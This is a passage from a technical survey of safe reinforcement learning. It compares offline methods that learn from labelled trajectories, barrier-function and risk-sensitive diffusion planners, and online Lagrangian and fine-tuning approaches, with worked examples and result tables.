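Certified safety curation discards the trajectories it classifies as unsafe. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, use unsafe trajectories as examples of what to avoid. They sort whole trajectories into a desirable set and an undesirable set. The desirable set contains the safe trajectories with the highest rewards. The undesirable set contains all the unsafe trajectories and, on some tasks, the safe ones with the lowest rewards.

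Of the six trajectories from the earlier sections, A, B and C are safe under a limit of 2. If the top third of these by reward counts as desirable and the bottom third as undesirable, B is desirable because it has the highest reward, and A is undesirable because it has the lowest. The unsafe trajectories, D, E and F, are also undesirable. C is in neither set.

The method first clones all the data to get a reference policy π_ref. It then trains a new policy π and scores each trajectory by

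ψ(τ) = α Σ γ^t log[π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)],

where α is now a scaling factor. The score is positive if π is more likely than the reference policy to take the recorded actions. Training raises the scores of desirable trajectories and lowers those of undesirable ones. The policy itself acts as the classifier, so the method doesn't need to estimate future costs.

On DSRL, this method met the cost limit on every BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive task. It averaged a reward of 0.53 on the driving tasks, against 0.18 for BC-Safe at a similar cost. On three tasks, training only on undesirable trajectories gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because the policy learned what to avoid but had nothing to imitate. Training only on desirable trajectories worked fairly well, and using both worked best. The labels are simple, but Gong and colleagues derived them from the exact total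 cost and reward of every trajectory.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, a later paper by the same three researchers, applies a similar score to clips in a method called PReSa. A labeller marks each clip as safe or unsafe, and picks which of two clips does the task better. Training makes the policy favour the better clips, under the constraint that its scores separate safe clips from unsafe ones well enough. A multiplier gives the constraint more weight when the policy violates it.

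The simulated labels in PReSa's main tests use a cost limit proportional to the length of the clip. If a 200-step episode has a limit of 20, a 50-step clip has a limit of 5. An episode is therefore safe if all its clips are safe. But a safe episode can still contain an unsafe clip, for example if it has eight violations and six of them occur within one 50-step clip.

With labels on 20,000 clips per task, PReSa met the limit on 31 of DSRL's 38 tasks, the same number as BC-Safe. Cloning only the safe clips met it on 21. So labels on clips can be useful, and the poor results from cloning safe clips seem to come at least partly from how that method uses the labels. PReSa was often conservative, averaging a reward of 0.25 in SafetyGymnasium compared with 0.34 for BC-Safe.

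*OSIL* requires the fewest labels. A user supplies a small set of trajectories to avoid, such as recordings of drivers running red lights, and a large unlabelled set of trajectories that earn high rewards but vary in safety. A network learns a cost for each step so that the trajectories to avoid have higher total costs than the unlabelled ones. The policy then imitates the unlabelled set while avoiding actions with high predicted future costs.

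Some unlabelled trajectories may be as dangerous as the bad examples, so individual training comparisons can be wrong, but the method only needs them to be right on average. On six DSRL tasks, its safety was comparable to that of CDT trained with true costs and rewards. On a circling task, the results gradually worsened as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to 5, because a few examples can't represent every kind of violation. The learned cost also has no fixed unit, so a user can't ask for at most 20 violations. Comparisons between clips don't provide a fixed unit either, so Haroon and Fleming also need labels that refer to the limit.

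### Labeller error

Every judgement in Haroon and Fleming's experiments came from the benchmark's own cost function. They simulated errors in the comparisons by reversing up to 30 per cent of them. The share of unsafe selections rose by 5 to 14 percentage points on navigation tasks and by 38 points for the swimmer, but wrong certificates stayed within the 10 per cent bound. They got similar results with a simulated labeller that made most of its mistakes on close calls.

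The 200 one-bit labels, however, were always correct, and the guarantee depends on them. If a labeller misses 30 per cent of the episodes that exceed the limit, a selection that is 35 per cent unsafe appears to be about 25 per cent unsafe. A certificate that at most 25 per cent of episodes are unsafe then guarantees only that the true share is at most 0.25 / 0.7, or about 36 per cent. Such mistakes are plausible, because a labeller may have to count violations over 1,000 steps to judge whether an episode exceeded a limit of 25.

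In a similar test, the researchers flipped a random share of PReSa's safety labels. The table shows the normalized cost on four BulletSafetyGym tasks.

| Task | No errors | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball running | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| Ball circling | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Drone running | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Drone circling | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

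PReSa stayed within the safety limit on all four tasks when 10 per cent of the labels were randomly flipped, but exceeded it on two tasks when 30 per cent were. Human errors are probably harder to tolerate than random ones, because people may repeatedly mislabel the same kind of dangerous behaviour as safe.

PReSa also collected labels from people for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Human evaluators, who didn't know which method had produced each drive, judged 85 per cent of PReSa's drives safe. They judged 77 per cent safe for a method trained on people's overall preferences, which mixed safety with task performance, and 63 per cent for a version of CDT trained on rewards and costs learned from human feedback. This supports asking people about safety separately, but the test was small. If each score rests on 30 drives, ten for each of three seeds,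 PReSa's lead over the overall-preference method at the intersection, 87 against 80 per cent, is only two drives.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could in principle make such judgements more cheaply. Haroon and Fleming cite recent work that uses learned models, including a vision-language model, to score recordings before cloning, but they note that this work focuses on completing tasks and doesn't address safety limits.

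## Planners that use no safety labels

All the methods described so far learn about safety from labels on the recordings, but two other approaches train on recordings without safety labels. In one, a person writes the safety rule as a formula, and a program enforces it while the model generates a plan. In the other, the planner estimates a plan's risk from the spread of returns that similar behaviour has earned.

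### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive if the state x is safe and negative if it isn't. A controller that starts in a safe state stays safe if its actions always satisfy

dh/dt + k · h ≥ 0,

where k is a positive constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all. The function is a valid barrier only if every safe state offers at least one action that meets this condition.

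Suppose a robot is approaching a wall and can set its speed v directly. If h is the distance d to the wall, then h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ k · d. With k = 0.5 per second, the robot may move at up to 5 metres a second from 10 metres away and up to 1 metre a second from 2 metres away, and its speed must be zero at the wall. If a planner requests 6 metres a second at 10 metres, a safety filter lowers the speed to 5, but it leaves a request for 3 unchanged.

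Distance alone doesn't work for the car in the FISOR section, whose brakes slow it by only 8 metres a second every second. At 20 metres from the wall and 20 metres a second, the condition would require an immediate drop to 10 metres a second. A valid barrier subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/16.

This gives 20 − 25 = −5, so the state is already unsafe. Someone who knows the braking rate can write down a boundary that FISOR has to learn from labelled data.

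### SafeDiffuser

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds barriers to Diffuser, the trajectory model of Janner and colleagues. It applies the barrier condition to every state in the plan, but measures time in denoising steps instead of seconds. At each step, Diffuser proposes a change that makes the plan slightly cleaner. Solving a small optimization problem, called a quadratic program, then gives the closest change that satisfies the condition.

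The plan starts as noise, so many of its states lie inside obstacles, where h is negative and the condition forces it to rise. If each denoising step must at least halve the violation, a point 4 metres inside an obstacle is at most 2 metres inside after one step and about four thousandths of a millimetre after 20. The violation shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so the guarantee depends on having enough steps.

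In a maze with one simple and one complex constraint, a plan satisfied each constraint if its value was at least zero. Plain Diffuser scored −0.98 and −0.89, while SafeDiffuser came within a millionth of zero on both. Steering with the constraint's gradient but without SafeDiffuser's hard correction still violated both constraints. SafeDiffuser's task score was about 0.8, compared with 1.0 for Diffuser, but individual scores varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. SafeDiffuser took 0.106 seconds per denoising step, compared with 0.007 for Diffuser, or about 27 seconds for a plan that requires 256 denoising steps.

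The correction can also trap parts of a plan. If the initial noise scatters neighbouring points to opposite sides of an obstacle, the barrier may keep them there, so the finished plan jumps across the obstacle. To address this, Xiao and colleagues propose either allowing violations early in denoising and gradually phasing them out, or starting with a looser boundary and tightening it until it matches the real one.

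### Safe plans and unsafe movements

A plan can satisfy every constraint and still be impossible to carry out, because the correction moves planned states without checking whether the robot can get from one to the next. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on a simulated one-legged hopper with a height limit. SafeDiffuser's plans all stayed within the limit, but the hopper's actual movements had a violation rate of 85 per cent.

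Jang and colleagues' own planner, SafeStreamingFlow, generates one state at a time and applies the barrier to the command the robot is about to carry out. It had no violations on the hopper task and scored 51, compared with 17 for SafeDiffuser. But its violation rate was 20 per cent on one of two simulated racetracks. Jang and colleagues also don't prove that a safe command will always exist, and in one maze their filter occasionally found none.

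*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same gap with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimizes a short sequence of actions using an explicit model of the robot's motion. It trains a diffusion model on demonstrations by a robot arm in a workspace without obstacles, then adds obstacles at test time. At each denoising step, one gradient pushes the plan away from the obstacles and another pulls it towards the goal. This resembles TREBI's guidance, but the gradients come from formulas instead of a learned cost predictor. In the second half of denoising, the controller also replaces each plan with a nearby one that obeys the safety constraints and the motion model.

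The table shows how often the arm reached its goal without breaking any constraint. CoBL uses gradients without the controller, and the last row gives the best result among the other planners tested.

| Planner | Static obstacles | Moving, scene 1 | Moving, scene 2 | Moving, scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SafeMPC | 80% | 100% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| CoBL | 5% | 10% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Diffuser | 5% | 20% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
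| Best of the others | 90% | 80% | 60% | 75% |

With static obstacles, CoBL reached the goal every time but almost never stayed within the constraints, so gradient guidance was not enough there. D-SafeMPC did best in all three scenes with moving obstacles. But Sayar and colleagues assume the planner is given each obstacle's position throughout the planning horizon, which is rarely possible with people or other vehicles. They ran only 20 evaluations per planner, so small differences between planners mean little.

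### Planning in a single step

*ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, November 2026) removes most of the computation. It starts from a model that learns the average direction from noise to a finished plan, so the model can produce a plan in one step or a few. Such large steps undermine the usual barrier condition, which limits only how fast h changes at a given moment, so *ASAP* instead constrains the state where the step ends.

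ASAP uses the signed distance h to the nearest obstacle boundary, which is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside. If a planned point lies 0.3 metres inside an obstacle, moving it 0.3 metres to the nearest edge brings h exactly to zero. A linear formula for h is exact along this path, so the guarantee holds for any number of steps. With a single step, ASAP moves each unsafe point to the nearest safe one. Using several steps allows some violation at first, so the model can adapt the rest of the plan to the corrections.

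Huang and colleagues tested ASAP with constraints that were absent from the training data. ASAP, SafeDiffuser and SAD-Flower, another barrier method, satisfied all of these constraints in every task below. The table gives planning times in seconds.

| Task | ASAP | SafeDiffuser | SAD-Flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with two new obstacles | 0.06 | 17.08 | 35.84 |
| Hopper with a height limit | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.66 |
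| Stacking blocks with tighter joint limits | 0.10 | 68.75 | 37.21 |
| Real robot handing over an ice cream | 0.04 | 13.23 | 2.28 |

In the handover task, a robot arm handed an ice cream through a shop window, past a juicer that wasn't in the demonstrations. ASAP was over 200 times faster than SafeDiffuser and 57 times faster than SAD-Flower. The paper gives two different task scores for SafeDiffuser on this task, 0.30 and 0.94, so the comparison of task performance is unreliable.

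These tests check the generated plan, not the resulting movement. SafeDiffuser's plans for the hopper have no violations, but Jang and colleagues found many in the hopper's actual movement. ASAP's guarantee also covers only the plan, and Huang and colleagues leave consistency with the robot's dynamics to future work.

### What the user must supply

Planners with barriers need no safety labels, but they need other information when they act.

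| Method | Safety rule | Hazard positions | Model of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | Differentiable formula | Current | Not used in planning |
| ASAP | Signed distance | Current | Not used in planning |
| D-SafeMPC | Distance formula | Current and future | Required |
| SafeStreamingFlow | Quadratic formula | Current | Required |

SafeDiffuser and ASAP leave out the motion model, but a usable model is still needed to turn their plans into movements. A plan that just clears an obstacle may also hit it if the camera has misplaced the obstacle by 10 centimetres. One version of ASAP adds a safety margin, which works if the user knows how large the error can be. In the handover experiment, Huang and colleagues manually entered the positions of the ice cream and the customer's hand.

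Even with perfect information, a safety correction can push a robot into situations that its training data don't cover. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested this on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm handled objects while a ball moved across the table. Without a safety mechanism, the robot succeeded in 91 per cent of trials. With a barrier filter on its actions, success fell to 4 per cent. Their alternative, which brakes along the planned path instead of leaving it, succeeded in 69 to 72 per cent. Braking suits a robot arm, which is usually safe when it stops, but stopping a car on a motorway creates a new hazard.

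### Risk from the spread of returns

The other approach requires no formula for the hazard. It starts from the fact that two plans with similar average returns can have very different worst cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. Suppose a robot tries two routes ten times each, with these returns in ascending order:

- Shortcut: −100, 90, 95, 100, 100, 100, 100, 105, 105, 105
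- Detour: 60, 65, 65, 70, 70, 70, 75, 75, 75, 75

| Measure | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 80 | 70 |
| CVaR at 10% (the worst one) | −100 | 60 |
| CVaR at 20% (the worst two) | −5 | 62.5 |
| CVaR at 50% (the worst five) | 57 | 66 |

The shortcut has the higher average return, but the detour has the higher CVaR at all three levels. Value at risk, a related measure, is the return at the edge of the tail, whereas CVaR is the average within it. At 20 per cent, value at risk is the second-lowest return, which is 90 for the shortcut and 65 for the detour. The shortcut therefore scores higher on this measure, however bad the crash was.

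*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) steers a diffusion planner using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst α fraction of outcomes. A separate network takes a noisy plan and predicts a set of quantiles of its return, such as the value that 10 per cent of returns fall below. For that quantile, the training loss penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The planner estimates CVaR by averaging the predicted quantiles up to level α, and uses the gradient of this estimate to shift each denoising step towards plans whose worst returns are higher. The user can change α without retraining.

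The predicted spread of returns reflects both luck and differences in behaviour. Each recording has a single return, so the network learns the spread by comparing similar recordings. If half the drivers on a road were careless later in the trip, the predicted tail for a careful plan may include their accidents.

Gong tested RS-Diffuser on walking and running robots whose rewards dropped sharply when they moved too fast or lost their balance. RS-Diffuser had the highest reported CVaR at 10 per cent (the average return over the worst tenth of episodes) in all nine combinations of robot and dataset, and the highest average return in eight. On two of the mixed datasets, however, the reported CVaR is higher than the average return over all episodes, which is impossible, so the two columns may have been swapped. Many of the leads over the next best method, UDAC, are also smaller than the variation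 between random seeds.

In two navigation tasks, the direct route to the goal crossed a hazardous region with a large penalty. RS-Diffuser kept a simple point robot out of the region entirely, as did two earlier risk-sensitive methods. A four-legged robot spent 269 time steps there with RS-Diffuser, compared with about 292 with UDAC and 1,854 with a method that ignores risk.

Changing α had the intended effect, but a modest one. These are the results for a running robot trained on expert data.

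| Steering measure | Average of the worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% | 826 | 1,361 |
| CVaR at 10% | 793 | 1,409 |
| CVaR at 20% | 742 | 1,463 |
| Value at risk at 20% | 711 | 1,491 |

### When harm doesn't lower the reward

All of Gong's benchmarks subtract a penalty from the reward when the robot enters a dangerous state. A low return therefore indicates danger, and the size of the penalty determines how strongly the planner avoids that danger. If the crash on the shortcut had left a return of 80 instead of −100, the shortcut would have a CVaR of 80 at 10 per cent and would beat the detour on every measure, even though the robot still crashed.

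In DSRL's velocity tasks, breaking the speed limit raises the reward, so slow, safe episodes have low returns. Steering by the lower tail of returns, as RS-Diffuser does, would therefore favour violations. RS-Diffuser can do without a separate safety label only if the reward already penalises harm, and adding that penalty amounts to adding a cost label with a fixed weight.

### Comparison with labelled data

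Barriers have a clear advantage when a known type of hazard appears in a new place. ASAP and D-SafeMPC avoided obstacles that no recording contained, whereas labels on old recordings don't cover a juicer that someone has since put on the counter. No one has written a barrier for a hazard that nobody has thought of, but a human supervisor who stops an episode can label such a hazard without having defined it in advance. RS-Diffuser can also learn to avoid it if the hazard lowered the recorded returns.

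How well each approach handles a changed limit depends on the kind of limit. A user can widen the clearance around an obstacle or narrow a joint's range by changing one number in a barrier. When Huang and colleagues tightened the robot's joint limits by 30 per cent instead of 10, ASAP's plans stayed within them, though its block-stacking score fell from 1.75 to 1.10. But these barriers apply to every planned state, so they can't be used to set a limit such as ten violations per episode. TREBI and the planners conditioned on cost can accept such a limit, though they don't always meet it. RS-Diffuser's α sets a degree of caution, and no value of α corresponds to a particular number of violations.

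Labels are most useful for hazards that are hard to write as equations, such as tailgating or rough handling of a patient, because a person can often recognize them in a recording. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that constraints may be unknown in planning tasks, and suggest learning them from past trajectories. Methods such as FISOR already learn a safety boundary from recordings, but they need cost labels.

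## Online safe reinforcement learning compared with learning from labelled data

An online safe learner generates its own data. It acts, measures how unsafe the action was, adjusts its policy and tries again, often for millions of steps. It still needs a way to detect each safety violation, but nobody has to collect or label recordings beforehand.

### A multiplier that follows the measured cost

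The usual online method maximizes reward minus λ times cost, as before, but updates λ with a measured cost instead of an estimate:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − κ)),

where C is the average cost over the latest round of episodes. Suppose the limit κ is 20, the step size η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0.5. Driving fast earns 30 more reward per episode than driving slowly but costs 40 more, so its net advantage is 30 − 40λ.

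| Round | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | λ before | λ after | Advantage of driving fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −6 |
| 2 | 35 | +15 | 0.90 | 1.05 | −12 |
| 3 | 10 | −10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | −8 |

Before the first update, fast driving has an advantage of 10. The update makes it a disadvantage, and the policy starts to favour slower driving. Because the policy changes gradually, the cost in round 2 is still above the limit and λ keeps rising. By round 3 the car is driving more cautiously than it needs to. If the cost stays at 10, three more updates bring λ down to 0.65, and fast driving has the advantage again.

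Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace violations during training to this overshoot and oscillation. The ordinary update of λ only adds up past errors. They add one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to changes in cost, so λ can react before the excess builds up. The problem seems worse under strict limits. *SGPC* (2026) reports that in several tasks, methods with a multiplier oscillated more around the limit as it became tighter.

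The extra terms don't always help. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between the method with extra terms and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a robot car had to reach a goal, the method with extra terms averaged a cost of 13.7 per episode during training, but one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more. An algorithm with no safety constraint averaged 19.9. Their own method, which shows the agent how much of its allowance remains, averaged 0.2.

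### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm, CPO, that controls each change to the policy instead of waiting for a penalty to take effect. In every round, CPO looks for a policy that earns more reward, has an estimated cost within the limit and stays close to the current policy. The new policy must stay close because the cost is estimated from the current policy's episodes, which provide little information about a very different policy. If the proposed step would raise the cost too much, CPO takes a smaller one (*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2025).

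*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) bounds how far a single update can exceed the cost limit, but its practical algorithm only approximates the update in the theory. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) list results for five navigation tasks after 10 million training steps. The average cost was 51.8 for CPO and 27.7 for PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a Lagrange multiplier. *FOSP* doesn't give a cost limit for this comparison, but both averages exceed the limit of 25 that Haroon and Fleming used for navigation tasks in the same simulator.

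### Feedback, changed limits and simulators

An online learner can correct a wrong cost estimate in the next round, but a few episodes give only a rough measurement. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses three episodes per update in its experiments. Suppose a policy has a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest. Its average cost is 20, but 73 per cent of three-episode samples contain no cost. Under a limit of 10, λ would usually fall even though the policy's average cost is twice the limit.

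When the safety limit changes, an ordinary online learner has to train further and incurs new violations as it does, while a planner conditioned on cost needs no retraining. However, Wachi and colleagues point to an online method, constraint-conditioned policy optimization, that learns to handle many limits at once.

Online learning also depends much more on simulators. At ten actions a second, 10 million steps would take a real robot about 12 days of nonstop operation, and the early part of that training would be the most dangerous. Safety violations in a simulator harm nobody, but the policy may learn to exploit errors in the simulation. Offline training can use records of real traffic or patients where no good simulator exists, although most of the safety scores for offline planners also come from simulators.

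### Where the violations happen

Offline training adds no violations of its own, but collecting the data may have required many. DSRL's robot data came from online safe learners that broke their limits during training, and four of TREBI's datasets came from online agents that ignored cost altogether. DSRL's density filter also discards many raw episodes, so the published data contains only some of the violations that occurred.

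When offline data is recorded on a physical robot, the violations in it actually happened. Cao and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach a target without hitting obstacles, using a dataset that includes violations and failures alongside successful demonstrations. Leaving the violations out would have harmed training. In their simulated tests, a policy trained on mostly safe data earned high rewards but often broke the constraints. They attribute this to the model that predicts the outcomes of actions, which was trained on too few violations to predict costs well.

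Offline learning still has two advantages. Some recordings exist anyway, such as the ship tracks from the Singapore Strait, so using them causes no additional harm. Researchers can also reuse a dataset for any number of training runs, whereas each online run produces new violations. They have trained dozens of methods on DSRL without repeating the episodes that produced it.

The comparison should also include violations during use. Suppose an online learner averages 50 violations per episode over 1,500 training episodes and 10 per episode in use, while an offline policy commits none in training and averages 25 per episode in use. The online learner commits 75,000 violations in training, but the offline policy commits 15 more per episode in use, so their totals are equal after 5,000 episodes of use. This assumes that violations in training and in use are equally harmful, which isn't true if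 the training takes place in a simulator.

### Results on the same tasks

Few experiments compare the two approaches directly. Chen and colleagues come closest, testing one offline method and one online method on the same tasks at a limit of 20. The offline method, CPQ, is trained on DSRL data mixed with recordings of random behaviour. The online method, SAC-Lagrangian, uses a multiplier and starts from scratch. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

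| Task | Offline | Online, 20% of training | Online, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball circling | 166, 11 | 171, 89 | 242, 11 |
| Ball running | 262, 3 | 1,056, 75 | 315, 6 |
| Car circling | 265, 14 | 49, 16 | 115, 13 |
| Car running | 544, 72 | 337, 74 | 294, 7 |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 4.0, 39 | 1.2, 0 | 1.5, 0 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 113, 17 | 39, 0 | 1,074, 29 |

The offline policies met the limit on four of the six tasks. The online learner met it on three tasks a fifth of the way through training and on five at the end. Its early results included costs of 74 to 89, and offline training avoids these violations. Neither approach had consistently higher rewards.

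These results don't settle which approach is better. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept online training short, at 500 updates for the first four tasks, or about 1,500 episodes at three per update. In ball circling, a policy that started from offline training reached a reward of 604 within the limit, so the online learner's 242 was far from the best possible. CPQ is also one of the weaker offline methods. Replacing it with BEAR-Lag reduced the offline cost in car running from 72 to 17. In that task, the choice of offline method therefore mattered more than the choice between offline and online learning at the early checkpoint.

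Neither CPQ nor BEAR-Lag is a generative planner, and results from separate papers can't supply the missing comparison. In Cao and colleagues' table, FOSP has an average cost of 0.54, far below the costs of the two classic online methods. But FOSP was trained for 1 million steps offline and 0.5 million online, while the other two were trained for 10 million online. FOSP is also designed to avoid all violations, whereas a method with a Lagrange multiplier lets cost rise towards the allowed limit.

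Normalized costs can mislead in the same way. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) sets a cost limit of 0 for the methods that accept one, then divides their costs by 10 for scoring. Rescaling these scores to a limit of 20 wouldn't make them comparable with others, because the policies would probably behave differently if trained for that limit.

### Adjusting the targets during use

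A planner trained offline can also learn from the costs it incurs in use, without retraining. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes such a method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS). Wachi and colleagues train a Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) on recordings and freeze it. Its actual reward and cost often differ from the targets a user enters, so PLS searches for the pair of targets that gives the highest actual reward while keeping the actual cost within the limit. The search adjusts only these two numbers rather than the many thousands of weights in a neural network.

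The search relies on Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process fits a smooth function to a few noisy measurements and gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every other point. The standard deviation is small near points already measured and larger further away. PLS uses one Gaussian process for reward and another for cost, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with target pairs known to be safe, such as a modest reward and a cost near zero.
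2. Run the policy with one pair for 20 episodes and record its average reward and cost.
3. Update both Gaussian processes and calculate a cautious upper bound on the cost of each candidate pair.
4. Among the pairs whose bound is within the limit, try the most uncertain one that could help to show that further pairs are safe.
5. Once little uncertainty remains, switch to the safe pairs that could have the highest reward.

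The upper bound in round j is the predicted cost plus α standard deviations, where

α = √(2 ln(M j² π² / (6Δ))).

M is the number of candidate pairs, Δ is the allowed probability of failure and π is the constant 3.14159... With 100 candidate pairs and Δ = 0.05, α is 4.0 in the first round and 5.0 in the tenth.

Suppose the cost limit is 20. A pair with a predicted cost of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 has an upper bound of 16, so PLS can try it. A pair with a predicted cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 2 has an upper bound of 23, so PLS cannot try it, although it would probably be safe. If testing the first pair halves the second pair's standard deviation, the second pair's bound in round two is 19.4, and PLS can then try it.

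Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair the search tries has an average cost within the limit. They also prove that the search eventually finds a pair whose reward is close to the best that it can safely reach. The safety proof needs three main assumptions:

- At least one safe pair is known at the start.
- The Gaussian process describes the relation between targets and actual cost correctly, including the noise in the measurements.
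- The cost changes no faster than a known rate L as the targets change.

The guarantee applies to average cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. Even with the best pair of targets, the policy may not be optimal, because PLS can only select among behaviours that the frozen transformer already produces.

In the experiments, L was 0. Taken literally, the rule in the proof would then declare every pair safe as soon as one was, so the program presumably checked each pair's own upper bound, as in the steps above. That is reasonable, but it makes safety depend entirely on the Gaussian process. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate Gaussian process isn't always feasible, and a few of the policies that PLS tried during its search broke the limit.

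PLS was tested on nine DSRL tasks with five runs each. The baseline CDT used the cost limit as its cost target and the highest reward in the data as its reward target. These are normalized results for five of the tasks at a limit of 20.

| Task | Cost, CDT | Cost, PLS | Reward, CDT | Reward, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, circling | 2.23 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Drone circling | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
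| Car circling | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Hopper velocity | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

PLS met the limit on all nine tasks, and CDT on seven. On the first task, better targets cut the cost by almost two thirds for a small loss of reward. On the hopper task, the search increased reward by using cost allowance that had been left unused. PLS also met a limit of 40 on all nine tasks with the same trained policies.

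Some of this advantage comes from information that PLS could gather by running trial episodes in the environment, which the baselines could not do. Wachi and colleagues left online learners out of the paper because such methods often violate constraints during training.

The requirement for a safe starting point may be harder to meet on tasks that involve reaching goals or pressing buttons. Wachi and colleagues included no such tasks among their nine, for each of which they specified a range of starting targets, with cost targets between 0 and 5. On eight goal and button tasks, Haroon and Fleming found that CDT exceeded the limit at every cost target they tried, including 5. A lower reward target might provide a safe start on those tasks, but nobody has shown that it does.

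### Fine-tuning an offline policy online

Fine-tuning changes the policy itself, so it can correct behaviour that no choice of targets would fix. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that fine-tuning is "not a loophole around safety". Once a policy starts collecting new data, it must meet the same safety requirements as any online learner.

Costs can jump when a policy moves from offline to online training. Chen and colleagues compared their own method, Marvel, with simply continuing to train their offline policies using the online algorithm. The table gives costs at a limit of 20.

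| Task | Offline | Direct, 20% of training | Direct, end | Marvel, 20% of training | Marvel, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball circling | 11 | 0 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| Ball running | 3 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Car circling | 14 | 71.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Car running | 72 | 64.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 17 | 180.5 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |

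Of the four offline policies that met the safety cost limit, three exceeded it a fifth of the way through direct fine-tuning. The half-cheetah's safety cost rose more than tenfold as it learned to run faster. In the ball-circling task, the policy instead became so cautious that its reward fell from 166 to 55.

The caution comes from the offline cost estimates. Offline methods deliberately raise the estimated cost of unrecorded actions, while most recorded steps have no cost, so the agent has little reason to try anything new. The multiplier λ can also start online training far too high. In ball circling, BEAR-Lag ended offline training with λ at about 1,500, but the online learner needed about 0.65. With a step size of 0.01 and a policy that incurs no cost, each update would lower λ by only 0.2, so λ would take about 7,500 updates to come down. Starting λ at zero instead leaves the agent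 with no cost penalty at first.

Before fine-tuning, Marvel re-estimates the offline policy's future reward and cost from the recordings, without the extra penalty on unrecorded actions. It then adjusts λ with a faster version of Stooke and colleagues' method. Marvel was within the cost limit at both checkpoints on all six tasks, but Chen and colleagues note that its cost can spike soon after the switch to fine-tuning. In car running with a BEAR-Lag policy, the cost rose from 17 to 60 before falling to 19.2.

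Other methods keep the offline policy as a guide while a new policy learns. FOSP lets both policies propose an action and usually picks the one with the better balance of estimated reward and cost. Cao and colleagues used it to fine-tune a policy on a real robot arm, with obstacles that were absent from the recordings. Across three tasks, the arm violated the constraints in 50 to 60 per cent of tests before fine-tuning, 40 to 45 per cent during it and 20 to 30 per cent afterwards. Violations didn't rise when fine-tuning began, but the offline policy's rate was already very high. Each figure comes from 20 tests, so a difference of 10 percentage points is two tests.

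*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how much of the cost limit the agent has already used. Suppose a robot hand has a limit of 30 and has incurred a cost of 22, which leaves 8. If the guide's action has an estimated future cost of 6 and the new policy's action has one of 5.5, RBGA uses the guide's action, because 6 is within the remaining 8 and at most 1 higher than the new policy's estimate. If the guide's estimate is 7, RBGA uses the new policy's action, because the difference is more than 1. If both estimates exceed the remaining allowance, RBGA uses the action with the lower estimate. The guide's role shrinks to nothing over the first 40,000 of 100,000 training iterations.

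In four simulated tasks with robot hands, tracking the allowance brought the cost within the limit earlier in training without reducing reward. It didn't prevent early violations. The theory permits them too, since its bound lets the guide add up to

(1 + 2ε) × 37.5

to the expected cost of a 75-step episode, where ε is the error in the cost estimates. Even with perfect estimates, that is more than the entire limit of 30. Yu and colleagues trained in 512 parallel simulations, for about 41 million steps by their settings, and moved only the finished policy to a real robot.

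*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a separate recovery policy for real-world manipulation. During fine-tuning, the recovery policy's action replaces the task policy's whenever the predicted cost over the next few steps is too high. This protection depends on the cost prediction, and fine-tuning can take the robot into situations for which the cost predictor has little data.

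## Coverage and distribution shift

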